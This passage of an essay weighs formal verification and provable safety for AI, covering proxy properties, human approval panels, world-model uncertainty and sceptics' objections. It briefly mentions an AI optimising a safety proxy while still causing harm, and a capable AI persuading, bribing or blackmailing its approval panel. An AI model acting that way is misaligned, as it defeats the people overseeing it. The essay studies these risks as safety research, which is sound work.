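Certified(s, t) ≅ at time t the national screening body's register lists sequence s as approved

∀m, s, t (Make(m, s, t) ⇒ Certified(s, t))

Any clerk can check the register, and engineers can plausibly build a machine that obeys the rule. But the proof does not show that the approved sequences are safe, because the screening body now makes that judgement. A criminal might also order several approved fragments and join them by hand. And because the rule is strict, a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval.

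A physical limit works similarly. A household robot whose arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres a second is unlikely to break anyone's bones by striking them, and its speed is easy to measure. But the limit doesn't prevent other harms, such as handing someone the wrong pills, and it makes the robot worse at clearing the table.

Sometimes the narrower property is also the one people care about most. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safety for a whole car even if they can't specify what its camera should recognise. The rule "the car never touches anything while moving faster than walking pace" can be written without defining "pedestrian". In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) reach a related conclusion about much more powerful systems. They expect current methods to cope with requirements that limit what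 a system can do, but not with requirements about what goals it should have. They also note that even with a formal rule about paperclips, someone has to say what counts as a paperclip in the real world, and that this leaves loopholes.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, is a recent example of a narrow proof. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, AI agents took four weeks to verify several cryptographic properties, with people reviewing key stages. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The team also tried the method on old versions with known flaws and could not verify them. This is a useful check on a specification, because a property that held even for the broken versions would have been too weak to matter.

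A narrow property is most dangerous when developers treat it as a measure of the broad one. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for the stand-in. If developers reward the robot for finishing chores under the speed limit, it may finish them in ways that are slow but still dangerous. The proof should therefore call the limit "arm speed" rather than "safety".

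### Asking people, or learning the term

A second option is to leave "harm" in the specification but let people judge whether a plan is harmful. The proof then shows only that the AI carries out no plan until a panel has approved it, much as the deletion rule required an approver. This suits rare decisions with serious consequences. It is slow, and panel members can make mistakes or disagree, so the agreement tests for recognition rules also apply to them. They also have to judge a plan before anyone can see its results. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a capable AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail a small group, and would rather have secure hardware enforce precise conditions. But people would still have to judge what counts as harm when they write those conditions, with more time than the panel but less information.

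Developers can also train a model on people's verdicts and use it as the term's recogniser. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate specifications, or a probability distribution over them, because the verdicts won't determine a single one. They also suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidates differ. This would be an easy way to find hard cases for the people who have to choose between the candidates.

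Carrying the uncertainty through the proof can allow a treatment that exceeds the harm limit under a reading that may well be the right one. Suppose a survey leaves a hospital 60% confident that patients measure harm against no treatment and 40% confident that they measure it against A. The average harm from B is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.4 patients in 100. A limit of 13 would allow B, even though B harms 16 in 100 when measured against A.

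The hospital could instead require a choice to stay within the limit under every reading. If it accepts all three defaults in the earlier table, the worst figures are 40 for no treatment, 16 for A and 16 for B. A limit of 10 would then forbid all three options, and the doctors have no others. More data about patients' views could narrow the range of readings, but if patients disagree, a larger survey will only measure the disagreement more precisely.

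### The sceptics' case

Andrew Dickson argued in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, such as programs, but no comparable guarantees about the physical world. He thought the threats that worry people most involve processes too complicated to model well enough, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use it. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. The developer of the DNA synthesiser could prove that its software consults the register, but proving that no approved molecule will ever make anyone ill would require a model of the human body that does not exist.

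An earlier, broader objection appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real general AI would stay close to a goal such as treating humans safely. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Physics seems to be the lesser worry. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that there is good reason to think today's theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification could require the system to stay within those conditions. But they grant that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells. This is close to Dickson's point about initial conditions.

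They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 37% for 10,000 steps and 99% for 100. They also suggest watching for signs that the model is wrong and approving a system only for a limited time. A short period helps because the bound falls as the number of steps grows. But somebody has to justify the value of ε, and the error rate of judging whether a stranger in a crowd is worse off may be much harder to estimate than the error rate of a thermometer.

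Their next reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks prediction is hopeless, but it does not quite show that such models would be enough for a safety specification. A planner has to predict only the events its plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way the plan might hurt somebody, in terms that people can connect to injuries. An AI might predict a factory's output perfectly without representing the health of the people downstream.

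They also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is the best argument for the programme. Testing a chatbot for months, for example, assumes that its users will resemble the testers, and testers seldom write that down. But this is a reason to prefer formal models to informal methods, and it doesn't address Dickson's complaint, which was about the strength of the promised guarantee.

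Tegmark and Omohundro promise the most. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any sentence true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, "there *must* be a way to violate it", and a powerful AI may find it. The argument is sound for a program on a fully described computer, but it goes too far when applied to harm to people. A "model" in Gödel's theorem is an interpretation that satisfies the axioms, so a missing proof shows only that the property fails under some such interpretation, which may not match the real world. The axioms written in the zoo's five terms don't mention a fence, so they can't prove that visitors won't climb in, even though a zoo with a tall enough fence may never have a climber.

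Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AI system cannot do what is provably impossible. However, it can do something that a proof's terms do not describe or that the proof's premises wrongly exclude.

The sceptics and the proponents agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Dickson's argument allows for proofs about software, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting there. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that verification works for narrow properties with reliable rules. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges collapsed in the 1870s, before better theory cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers needed that theory, but it also helped that observers rarely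 disagree about whether a bridge has collapsed.

The harder claim, that a proof can keep a general AI system from harming people in an open environment, remains untested. Safeguarded AI would have begun to test it by trying guarantees in energy networks and clinical trials. Without the planned second phase, the evidence will have to come from the smaller first-phase projects or from other work.
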